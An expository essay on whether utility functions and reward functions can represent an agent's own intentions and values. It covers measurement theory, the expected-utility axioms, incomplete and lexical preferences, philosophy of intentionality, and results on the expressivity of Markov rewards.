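# Can mathematics represent intention and value, and not only assigned objectives?

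## What the question asks

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes a goal with a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through numerical feedback, instead gives a number to each step of a task. Often someone writes the function down, as when an engineer decides that a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and loses ten for each collision. An assigned objective is a goal that a designer or an observer wrote down in this way, rather than one that the system has by its own nature or history. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have asked, mostly in separate literatures, whether mathematics can also describe intentions and values that belong to the system itself.

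People use the word "goal" for very different things. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. A chess program searches through possible moves and picks the one it rates highest. A bacterium swims towards food by changing direction less often while the concentration of nutrients around it is rising. A woman who promised her brother on Monday that she would help him move house gets up early on Saturday and does it, although she would rather sleep. Hardly anyone believes the thermostat wants warmth in the way the woman wants to keep her word, but people do disagree about the chess program and the bacterium.

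### How mathematics represents anything

Length is a good place to start, because nobody doubts that numbers can represent it. Put two rods side by side and one may stick out beyond the other. Put them end to end and they make a longer rod. Numbers have relations that behave in the same way, "larger than" and addition. To measure length is to give each rod a number so that the relations match:

length(a) ≥ length(b) exactly when rod a is at least as long as rod b

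length(a joined to b) = length(a) + length(b)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes this as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations a homomorphism. It lets one calculate with the numbers and apply the result to the rods. For example, two plus three is five, so a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod laid end to end will span a five-metre gap.

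Not every feature of the numbers carries information, though. A rod two metres long is also about 79 inches long, and changing the unit tells us nothing new about the rod. The ratio between two lengths stays the same, so a rod twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes even the ratios. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and in Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees. Comparisons of differences still hold after the conversion. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius equals the step from 50 to 60, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees.

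In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they allow. A length scale allows multiplication by any positive number. The Celsius scale also allows adding a constant to every temperature. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, gives only an order, so it allows any change that preserves that order. Similarly, when numbers represent goals, the claim that an agent values one outcome twice as much as another is meaningful only if it remains true under every change the scale allows.

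A representation theorem is a proof that things that obey certain axioms can be represented by numbers of a certain kind, usually with a proof of how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. Early measurement theorists proved one for magnitudes such as length, using axioms about how things are ordered and joined. The expected-utility theorem is a similar result for preferences. In *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure*, Suppes recommended searching for such theorems as generally the best way to understand the structure of a complex theory.

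Desires cannot be laid end to end as rods can, and this long seemed a serious obstacle to measuring them. The physicist Norman Campbell argued on these grounds that psychologists could put sensations in order but could not measure them as one measures length. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey found a method of measurement that requires no joining. Suppose that how much a person likes a reward depends on its size and on the delay before it comes. An experimenter can choose a fixed increase in delay and find the increases in size that exactly make up for it. Each such increase then counts as one equal step in how much size matters to the person. If the person's rankings obey the right axioms, these comparisons alone yield scales for both size and delay.

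So goals can be represented with numbers. It is less clear what we can learn from the numbers about whatever they measure. A realist about measurement thinks that length is a property of the rod and that the number is an estimate of it. The physicist Ernst Mach held, about temperature, that no fact settles which thermometer fluid expands most evenly until people pick one as the standard. Rizza (2025) complains that philosophers still lack a satisfactory understanding of what the later theorems of measurement accomplish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* reports a parallel dispute about scientific models. Some authors think that a match in structure makes one thing represent another, and others think that it depends on what people do with the model. A function might fit an agent's choices perfectly even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it.

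### Preferences, utilities, rewards and policies

A preference relation ranks any two options by whether one is at least as good as the other for the agent. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option has the higher expected number. The expected number is the average over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A ranking of outcomes does not always settle what an agent should do. *Values*, a short online guide to how theorists model what agents want, gives a simple example. Going left leaves the world as it is, and going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. The good outcome ranks first, the unchanged world second and the bad outcome last. Suppose the good outcome has a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, with even chances, so that going right has an expected utility of 5. The agent should then go right if the unchanged world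 has a utility of 4, but left if it has a utility of 6. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the numbers also represent how far apart the outcomes are, and the choice depends on that.

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected sum. A chess program might receive 1 for delivering checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does given what it has observed. A thermostat's whole policy might be "below 20 degrees, heat; otherwise, stop", which includes no goal. An observer can say that the thermostat aims to keep the room from getting cold, and can write that goal as a utility function, but doing so doesn't change how the thermostat works.

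*Values* treats the utility function as an idealization for this sort of reason. Most things we might count as agents have no such function inside them, and a system can move the world toward states that rank higher on some ranking without containing the ranking. It is also hard to say what the function's inputs should be. In the simplest theory they are complete states of the world, but a real agent has only a simplified model of the world. When the agent learns, its model changes, sometimes so much that its old values no longer refer to anything in it. Someone who cares about family honour and then stops believing in honour has this problem.

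### Value, intention and intentionality

"Value" can mean an attitude, which is an agent's wanting or prizing something, or it can mean the merit of something worth having whether or not anyone wants it. A smoker values cigarettes that do him no good, and a vaccine is good for a baby who has no desire for it. Utility functions represent attitudes. They give the order and strength of an agent's preferences, even if those preferences are foolish. Philosophers disagree about whether anything has worth apart from attitudes. A complete mathematics of attitudes would leave little about value to explain if nothing does, but otherwise it would leave out what attitudes can be right or wrong about.

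"Intention" has at least three uses, and both Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begin with them. People do things intentionally, they do things with a further purpose, and they intend to do things later. The woman with the promise does all three. On Saturday she carries boxes intentionally, and she does it to keep her word. She has intended to help since Monday, when there was nothing to carry.

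The uses of "intention" do not always apply together. A man who drums his fingers on the table may do so intentionally but for no purpose, and someone can intend to review a book that he has not yet opened. Cases like the unopened book were a problem for the philosopher Donald Davidson. In his early theory, giving the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of a desire and a belief behind it, but here there is no action yet to redescribe. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman treats planning as central because people settle in advance on what they will do, and a theory built only from desires and beliefs misses this. Anscombe's followers explain intention through action in progress. Both sides need to explain how the uses are related, since Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has several meanings. A mathematical formula that represents the purpose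 of an act may therefore fail to represent a plan for next week.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and is different from intention despite the similar spelling. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of a map, whose lines are about the streets of a town, and a fuel gauge, whose needle is about the petrol in the tank. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs and fears.

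A mental state can be about something that does not exist. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of a person who wants a two-ton diamond, although there is no such diamond. In another of its examples, a man hopes his sister will marry Jones, unaware that Jones is the Mad Strangler. He does not, in the ordinary sense, hope she will marry the Mad Strangler. But in the actual world, her marrying Jones and her marrying the Mad Strangler are the same event, so a function defined on actual events must give both the same number. To represent his hope, the function must range over ways the world might be for all he knows, including those in which Jones is harmless. To represent even a simple wish, a theorist must therefore describe the world as the agent sees it.

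### Where a goal comes from

Maps and fuel gauges have no minds, and on the usual view they get their intentionality, or aboutness, from people who do. A thick blue line means the river because mapmakers and readers take it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Speaks defines original intentionality as the kind that one cannot explain by pointing to something else that already has intentionality. On the common view, thoughts have original intentionality, and anything else that has intentionality gets it from thoughts.

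Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, applied the distinction to machines. In his view, we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because our tools extend our purposes, but this is a metaphor and proves nothing. He thought the same of computers that answer questions, and argued for it with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The man has everything that a program could supply, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

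Opponents replied that the man is only part of a larger system, which does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that he is the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This persuades only those who already accept that nothing in the man's head can understand Chinese unless he does, which the opponents deny. Searle did accept that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would understand.

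The philosopher John Haugeland applied the same contrast to goals, and Dennett and Haugeland repeat his examples in their entry. A printed encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their use. If we load it into a computer that answers questions, the computer's one goal, to answer correctly, is a by-product of ours. A chess computer seems more independent because it works to defeat its user, but its goal is still "artificial, derived". Dennett and Haugeland admit that this is a persuasive theme and not really an argument. Their entry goes on to reject the distinction, because Dennett thinks that human minds also have only the derived kind.

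The contrast gives "externally assigned" a definite meaning, whoever is right about minds. A goal is externally assigned when it is the system's goal only because somebody else has a goal. This definition does not depend on what the system is made of.

### Structure, ownership and error

The question of whether mathematics can represent intention and value involves several separate issues. One is structure, namely whether the formula preserves the relations that matter in the thing described, such as which outcome the agent prefers, by how much, for what reason and for how long. Another part of this issue is which features of the numbers come only from the choice of unit or zero.

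Even if the structure is right, we still have to ask what makes the goal the system's own. We can't tell from the formula alone, because an engineer can give a robot exactly the function that describes what some animal seeks.

Another part of the question is whether anything counts as the system getting it wrong, as opposed to doing something different. Philosophers call this normativity, the existence of a right and a wrong way for something to go. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If a worthless metal disc sets it off, that is a mistake. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which for years such machines could not distinguish from quarters. Accepting an American quarter is now the mistake. The mechanism hasn't changed, but different events count as mistakes because the users want the machine for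 a different purpose.

A thermostat has a trivial structure, and its owner chose the 20-degree target. If a lamp next to the sensor keeps the heating off while the room goes cold, the owner can call that a failure, but the switch has done what it always does at that temperature. A chess program has a far more complicated policy, and its blunders are blunders because somebody wanted it to win. If the buyer had wanted an opponent that a six-year-old could beat, the same moves would be good ones.

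Nobody picked a goal for the bacterium. Some chemicals attract bacteria without feeding them, and a bacterium that swims toward one seems to have gone wrong, by a standard related to staying alive. That standard may be a fact about the bacterium or a convenient way for biologists to talk, and deciding which is much harder than it was for the vending machine.

On Saturday morning, the woman may well prefer sleeping to keeping her promise. If she stays in bed, she gets what she most wants at that moment but still fails by a standard she accepted. A ranking of her wishes on Saturday leaves out this failure. A theorist can include it by assigning the promise a large number, but then has to explain where the number came from and why it should hold on a morning when she would rather it did not.

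## Utility functions as descriptions of preference

Decision theorists usually begin with an agent's preferences and work out which numbers, if any, describe them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard version of this approach in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences between risky options obey four axioms, some utility function describes those preferences, so nobody has to assign one.

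### The four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries, which lead to outcomes with known probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of an apple and a 30 percent chance of nothing. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that gives it with probability 1. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. "A ≿ B" means that A is at least as good as B for the agent. If B ≿ A also holds, the agent is indifferent (A ~ B); otherwise the agent prefers A (A ≻ B).

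Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the axioms for sequences of an agent's observations and actions, but they have the same form for any outcomes:

Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.

Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.

Independence means that A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.

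Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer either an apple or a banana, or to like them equally. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. For independence, Bowling and colleagues imagine two coins weighted the same way. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because the chocolate is the same. Continuity means that if an agent likes apples best and chocolate least, some weighting of an apple-or-chocolate coin makes flipping it just as good as getting a banana.

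Many people violate independence, as in an example the economist Maurice Allais found in the 1950s. Many people prefer a million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of a million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of a million removed from each option. Under independence, this change should not reverse the preference, so no utility function describes these people. Theorists disagree about whether the people are making a mistake or the axiom is too strict.

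### From preferences to numbers

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a function u with two properties. First, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≿ B. Second, the utility of a lottery equals the expected utility of its outcomes. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means the only changes that preserve both properties are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

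Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. Let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply all three utilities by 10 and add 5, we get 15, 12 and 5. These numbers describe the same agent, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. On both scales, the step from B up to A is three tenths of the step from C up to A. A has three times the utility of C on the second scale, but this ratio is meaningless, like a ratio of Celsius temperatures. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) points out that the freedom to choose the scale is a problem only if someone wants to use the numbers to measure satisfaction or well-being, for example to decide which of two people would enjoy a holiday more.

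The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with a lottery between the best outcome, A, and the worst, C. The utility is the chance of A at which the agent is indifferent between the outcome and the lottery, and continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. Suppose a fourth outcome, D, has a utility of 0.3. We can now predict whether the agent will prefer D or an even chance of B or C. By independence, we can replace B with the lottery the agent finds just as good, which gives a 0.7 chance of A. The even chance of B or C then amounts to a 0.35 chance of A and a 0.65 chance of C. The agent prefers this to D, which amounts to only a 0.3 chance of A. Every option can be reduced in this way to a chance of A rather than C, and the agent prefers the option with the higher chance of A.

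Claims about how much an agent prefers something are also claims about which lotteries it prefers. In the example, A is better than B by 0.3, and D is better than C by the same amount. Bowling and colleagues show how to express this equality without numbers, by saying that the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or C and a fair coin toss for B or D. The utility function therefore adds no information to the preferences.

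A utility function may also combine how much an agent values each outcome with how she feels about risk. Suppose A is £1,000, B is £500 and C is nothing. The agent would then accept a certain £500 in place of a lottery worth £700 on average. Perhaps the first £500 would pay her rent and the second would buy luxuries, or perhaps she hates gambling. B's utility of 0.7 fits both explanations.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

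Completeness is the axiom that matters most for how well utility represents values, because people often seem to have no ranking of very different things. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose that someone prefers neither, but would prefer a slightly better-paid legal career to the original one. If she considered the two original careers equally good, she would also have to prefer the better-paid legal career to the musical one. But she may well find that choice just as open as before. If so, she was not indifferent between the original careers, and her preferences are incomplete.

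Ruth Chang, another philosopher, made this small-improvement argument well known. She concludes that two options can be "on a par", which is different from one being better or the two being equal. Raz concludes that such options are incommensurable. A sceptic could reply that the woman does have a ranking but has not discovered it yet. That is sometimes true, and a week in a law firm might show her which career she prefers. But she might still have no preference after years in both careers, and then the only reason to believe in a hidden ranking is that the theory requires one.

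The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. People violate the others too, he noted, but completeness is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery that will probably give coffee and might give tea, and prefer the lottery when tea is more likely, yet be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the two are equally good. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) drops the axiom and still derives a utility function in which preferred options have higher numbers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. For example, suppose a woman prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. We could give A a utility of 1, A+ a utility of 2 and B a utility of 3. This correctly puts A+ above A, but it also puts B above both, which doesn't reflect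 any preference of hers.

A set of utility functions avoids this problem. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences obey the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that

A ≿ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B

Suppose that two functions describe the woman's preferences. They give A the values (3, 5), A+ the values (3.5, 5.5) and B the values (5, 3). Both functions rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. The first ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B, so she has no preference between A and B. She also has no preference between A+ and B, because the first function still ranks B higher, at 5 to 3.5. If a huge salary raised the legal career to (5.5, 7.5), both functions would rank it above B, and she would choose the law.

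The theorem does not imply that the individual functions correspond to anything in her, such as her love of music or her wish for security. We could add a third function, the average of the first two, without changing any of her preferences, because the average agrees with the first two whenever they agree with each other.

The mathematics is also harder for incomplete preferences than for complete ones. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if one assumes a stronger form of continuity. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* extends the study of sets of utility functions to more general spaces of options. It shows that the usual continuity axiom guarantees such a set if the space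 has countably many dimensions, but not if it has uncountably many.

Incomplete preferences can leave a person worse off. Suppose the woman holds an offer of A+. She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so she might swap A+ for B and then B for A. She would then have the same legal career as at the start, with a lower salary. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse, but then her choice between A and B depends on what she held before as well as on A and B themselves.

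### Values that allow no trade-off

An agent can rank every option and still have no utility function. Consider a man who cares about money but cares infinitely more about not betraying his friend. Let A be loyalty plus £100, B loyalty with no extra money, and C betrayal. He prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity would require some lottery between A and C that is exactly as good for him as B. No such lottery exists, because any chance of C, however small, makes a lottery worse for him than B, and a lottery with no chance of C is just A, which he prefers to B.

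Philosophers say that loyalty has lexical priority over money for this man because he compares options the way a dictionary orders words. He compares them by loyalty first, and by money only when they are equal in loyalty. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that obey all the axioms except continuity can be represented by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. Mathematics can therefore represent the man's values, though not with a single number for each option.

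Perhaps few people really have such values. Many parents say that no amount of money matters next to their child's life, yet drive the child across town to a cheaper shop, at a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Their choices suggest that they put a very high but finite price on safety. Or perhaps they do put safety first and don't think about the risk. To decide between these explanations, we have to know what preferences are and whether they can differ from what people choose.

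### A summary of choices or a measure of a mental state

Dietrich and List distinguish two views of preferences and utilities. Behaviourists hold that they are only redescriptions of what people do, so "she prefers law to music" means roughly that she chooses law, or would if she had the choice. Mentalists hold that they are real mental states, so the same sentence means that she wants law more or judges it better, which may explain her choice. On the mentalist view, we cannot observe these states directly but can infer them from their effects, as physicists infer electrons from the tracks they leave.

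Behaviourists can point to results that link choices to utilities without mentioning minds. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of food on Monday, when a second basket would have cost less, and buys the second on Tuesday, when the first would have cost less. No utility function that always ranks more food higher can fit both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a shopper's purchases contain no such conflict, either directly or through a longer chain of purchases, then some utility function fits them all. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that many different functions may fit the same finite record of purchases.

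In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They held that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim does not follow from the first. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist might use only choices as evidence and still study mental states.

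Dietrich and List's argument for mentalism has three premises. The first is that the best theories of economic choice all include something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. The second is that in any normal science, we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories require, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The third is that economics is a normal science. They conclude that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist as mental states. Their argument does not depend on expected utility theory, which Allais's example gives us reason to doubt as a description of people, because rival theories from psychology also include preferences.

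A more worrying objection is about what the conclusion means. Dietrich and List count something as a mental state partly because of the role it plays, and the role of a preference is to motivate action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, this sort of mentalism differs much less from behaviourism than its defenders suppose.

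Dietrich and List's best case for a real difference is an example from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, a guest can take a large, a medium or a small apple, and takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples explains this, since he takes medium over small when there is a large one and small over medium when there isn't. He is obviously being polite, since at home he would take the largest. But several explanations fit his choices equally well. He might care about manners for their own sake, or he might want his host to think well of him. A theory that treats these explanations as the same will miss that they predict different answers if we ask him, and different choices if he can take an apple while the host is out of the room.

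Thoma's defence of the behavioural reading in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) is stronger than Gul and Pesendorfer's because it does not depend on a general suspicion of minds. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation. Scientists also apply decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are patterns of choice, the same theory covers all these cases whenever the choices are consistent, and we need not know what caused them.

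Thoma also argues that mentalists attribute mental states that people do not have. We explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee. But in decision theory, her preference has to be about an outcome that includes every detail that matters to the choice, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. She may never have formed an attitude to anything so specific. Thoma proposes treating the detailed preferences as a description of how she chooses, then inferring the simpler desires that explain their pattern.

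This is persuasive about the details, but the theory still depends on the agent's mind. Thoma concedes that a theorist must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. For example, the dinner guest's choices become consistent if we count "the largest apple on the plate" and "an apple that is not the largest" as different options, but this description is good only because he notices the difference and cares about it. If theorists could divide up the options however they liked, they could make almost any behaviour look consistent.

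Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviouristic one to tell them how they ought to choose. The theorem helps to explain why. If utilities are strengths of desire that exist before any choice, someone can ask why she should maximize their average rather than give extra weight to the worst case. That question doesn't arise if utilities only represent her preferences, because anyone whose preferences obey the axioms already counts as maximizing expected utility.

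But advice of this kind is limited. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, considers an agent who accepts that there is no gap between what he chooses and what he prefers. It allows that he can use the theory to guide his actions only to a certain extent. He can check whether his choices are consistent, but if he faces a new kind of decision, his past choices may be consistent with either answer.

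### Where the preferences come from

To apply the theorem, someone has to supply the outcomes, their probabilities and the agent's preferences between lotteries. The statistician Leonard Savage later used further axioms to derive the probabilities from preferences as well, but his theorem still takes the preferences as given. The axioms require preferences to be consistent with one another but put almost no limit on their content, so a person who always prefers more suffering in the world to less can satisfy them. Andrews, who proposes using such axioms to test AI systems, stresses that a system could satisfy all of them and still have a terrible utility function.

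The theorem also holds no matter whose preferences it describes. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent that pursues its own preferences from one that pursues its designer's, but they use the same axioms for both. These include a fifth axiom, about time, which they need to turn preferences into rewards for single steps.

Even when the preferences are the agent's own, a utility function does not show how she came to have them. The woman who gets up on Saturday to help her brother has the same utility function whether she ranks keeping her word above sleep because she has thought about what she owes him or because a hypnotist gave her that ranking on Friday night.

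## Reward functions and who supplies them

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a goal with a reward for each step, instead of a utility for each final outcome. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a robot that collects empty drink cans might receive 1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it, and 0 at most other times. The chapter also contains Sutton's reward hypothesis, that maximizing the expected sum of a single number received at each step is a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

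Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis with examples. A robot learning to walk can receive a reward in proportion to how far it moves forward, and a robot in a maze can lose 1 for every step until it gets out. These examples show that rewards can express many goals, but not that they can express all of them. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a reward function can represent.

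### From whole histories to single steps

A history is a sequence of an agent's observations and actions, and a step is one observation together with the action that follows it. If an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories obey the four axioms of expected utility, some function u gives every history a utility. We can then define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the utility that the step adds:

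r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. Over a whole history, these rewards add up to the total change in utility, so the four axioms are enough for a reward of some kind. But the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it. Suppose a man wants exactly one cup of coffee on his desk, and a second cup would be as bad as none. A robot that brings him a cup should get 1 the first time and −1 the second time for the same action. In general, whoever calculates such a reward needs a complete memory of the past.

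Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that such a reward exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent prefers history A to history B by some amount. If we add the same step t to the start of both, the axiom requires the agent to prefer t·A to t·B by γ(t) times that amount. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t, but not on A or B.

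Suppose an agent has an even chance of a holiday or a dental appointment, and one of them must be delayed by a day. In the simplest case, a discount of 1, the agent does not care which one is delayed. If the discount is below 1, it would rather delay the dental appointment.

In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, and give it a utility of 0. Then t·B is just the single step t. If we call the utility of that step r(t) and write h for A, the equation becomes

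u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The theorem is that a reward and a discount of this form represent an agent's preferences exactly when the preferences obey all five axioms. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a history. For example, with a discount of 0.9 at every step, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a utility of 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05.

Rewards can be rescaled less freely than utilities. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, but adding a constant can change them. A robot that loses 1 for each step in a maze does best to leave quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, the robot gains 1 for each step and does best never to leave.

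### Preferences that depend on the past

The fifth axiom rules out some ordinary concerns. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe an agent that can reach the same place by two routes and then has to choose where to go next. The four utility axioms allow its preferred destination to depend on the route it took. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such preferences with an axiom of memorylessness, under which the past never affects how an agent ranks its possible futures. Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom is equivalent to their own fifth axiom if the discount may also be greater than 1.

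The value people place on an act often depends on what happened before it. Whom someone should repay depends on who lent her money, and whether the woman should get up on Saturday depends on what she promised her brother on Monday. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the description of Saturday's situation should include the promise. The reward can then depend on whether the woman helps someone she has promised to help. This works, but someone has to decide which parts of the past to include. A theorist who records Monday's promise and leaves out Monday's weather has already judged that promises matter.

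### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward function can express some goals. One such goal involves a hotel robot that greets one guest at the front door and then another at the back door. It can speak English or French at each door, and its choice does not affect where it goes next. The owner wants the robot to use the same language at both doors and doesn't care which.

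Let f(E) and f(F) be the rewards for English and French at the front door, and b(E) and b(F) the rewards at the back. The four policies have these values:

English at both doors: f(E) + b(E)

French at both doors: f(F) + b(F)

English, then French: f(E) + b(F)

French, then English: f(F) + b(E)

The values of the two good policies add up to f(E) + f(F) + b(E) + b(F), as do the values of the two bad ones. If both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, the good pair would have the larger sum, but the sums are equal, so no choice of the four rewards expresses the owner's goal. Discounting and repeated visits make no difference, because they only multiply each door's rewards by a weight shared by all four policies.

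The owner could give the robot a reward of 1 for each English greeting. English at both doors then has a value of 2, and the two mixed policies each have a value of 1. But French at both doors, which the owner likes just as much as English at both doors, has the lowest value, 0.

Abel and colleagues give a two-state example with the opposite goal, which is to do something different in each state. Another of their examples is the goal of always moving in the same direction on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains what such goals have in common. A Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state separately, and any policy that always takes one of those actions is optimal. If English and French are both among the best actions at each door, mixing them is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and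 scissors with equal probability.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random goals in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each goal was a set of acceptable policies, and they tested 200 goals for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the goals. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer goals a reward function could express. But people don't choose their goals at random, so these results don't measure how often a designer would face the problem in practice.

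The hotel owner could have the robot remember which language it used at the front door and reward it for using the same one at the back, or could use more than one reward. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that rewards with several numbers per step can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the hotel, the first number could be 1 for English at the front and −1 for English at the back, and the second could be −1 at the front and 1 at the back. If both totals must end at zero or above, only the two good policies succeed.

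### The agent's preferences and the designer's

Abel and colleagues describe reward as a message from a designer, Alice, to a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and looks for a reward function that will get Bob to do it. On their account, she must decide what the task is before she can express it as a reward function. Sutton and Barto also call the reward "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". They warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

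Bowling and colleagues call goals subjective when they are the agent's own preferences over what it observes and does. The agent can then compute its reward from its own observations. They call goals objective when they are a designer's preferences over what the designer observes, which may include things the agent cannot see. In that case the designer sends the reward to the agent.

The same theorem covers both cases because it requires only a set of sequences and a ranking of lotteries over them. If Alice's ranking of what she observes has the same pattern as an animal's ranking of its own experiences, the two have the same reward function. The formal condition for a subjective goal does not distinguish the two cases either. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to give itself a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean floor. The robot computes this reward entirely from its own observations,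 but the engineer chose it.

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary of the agent differently, treating reward as external to the agent even in animals, whose bodies presumably compute it. They do this because the reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A hungry animal, for example, cannot decide to find hunger pleasant. "External" here means beyond the agent's control, so a reward can be external even if nobody assigned it.

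### Objections to a single scale

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, often without noticing. One of these, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable, but happiness and justice may have no common measure, and it is hard to say how to value a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They also object that the independence axiom rules out some attitudes to risk. They would keep rewards but remain open to other ways of describing goals.

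An example from Bowling and colleagues shows that a Markov reward cannot capture some attitudes to risk. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds whichever number it did not receive first, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the steady total. To get that total, it must base its choice on the first number, and no Markov reward for the present choice alone produces that behaviour.

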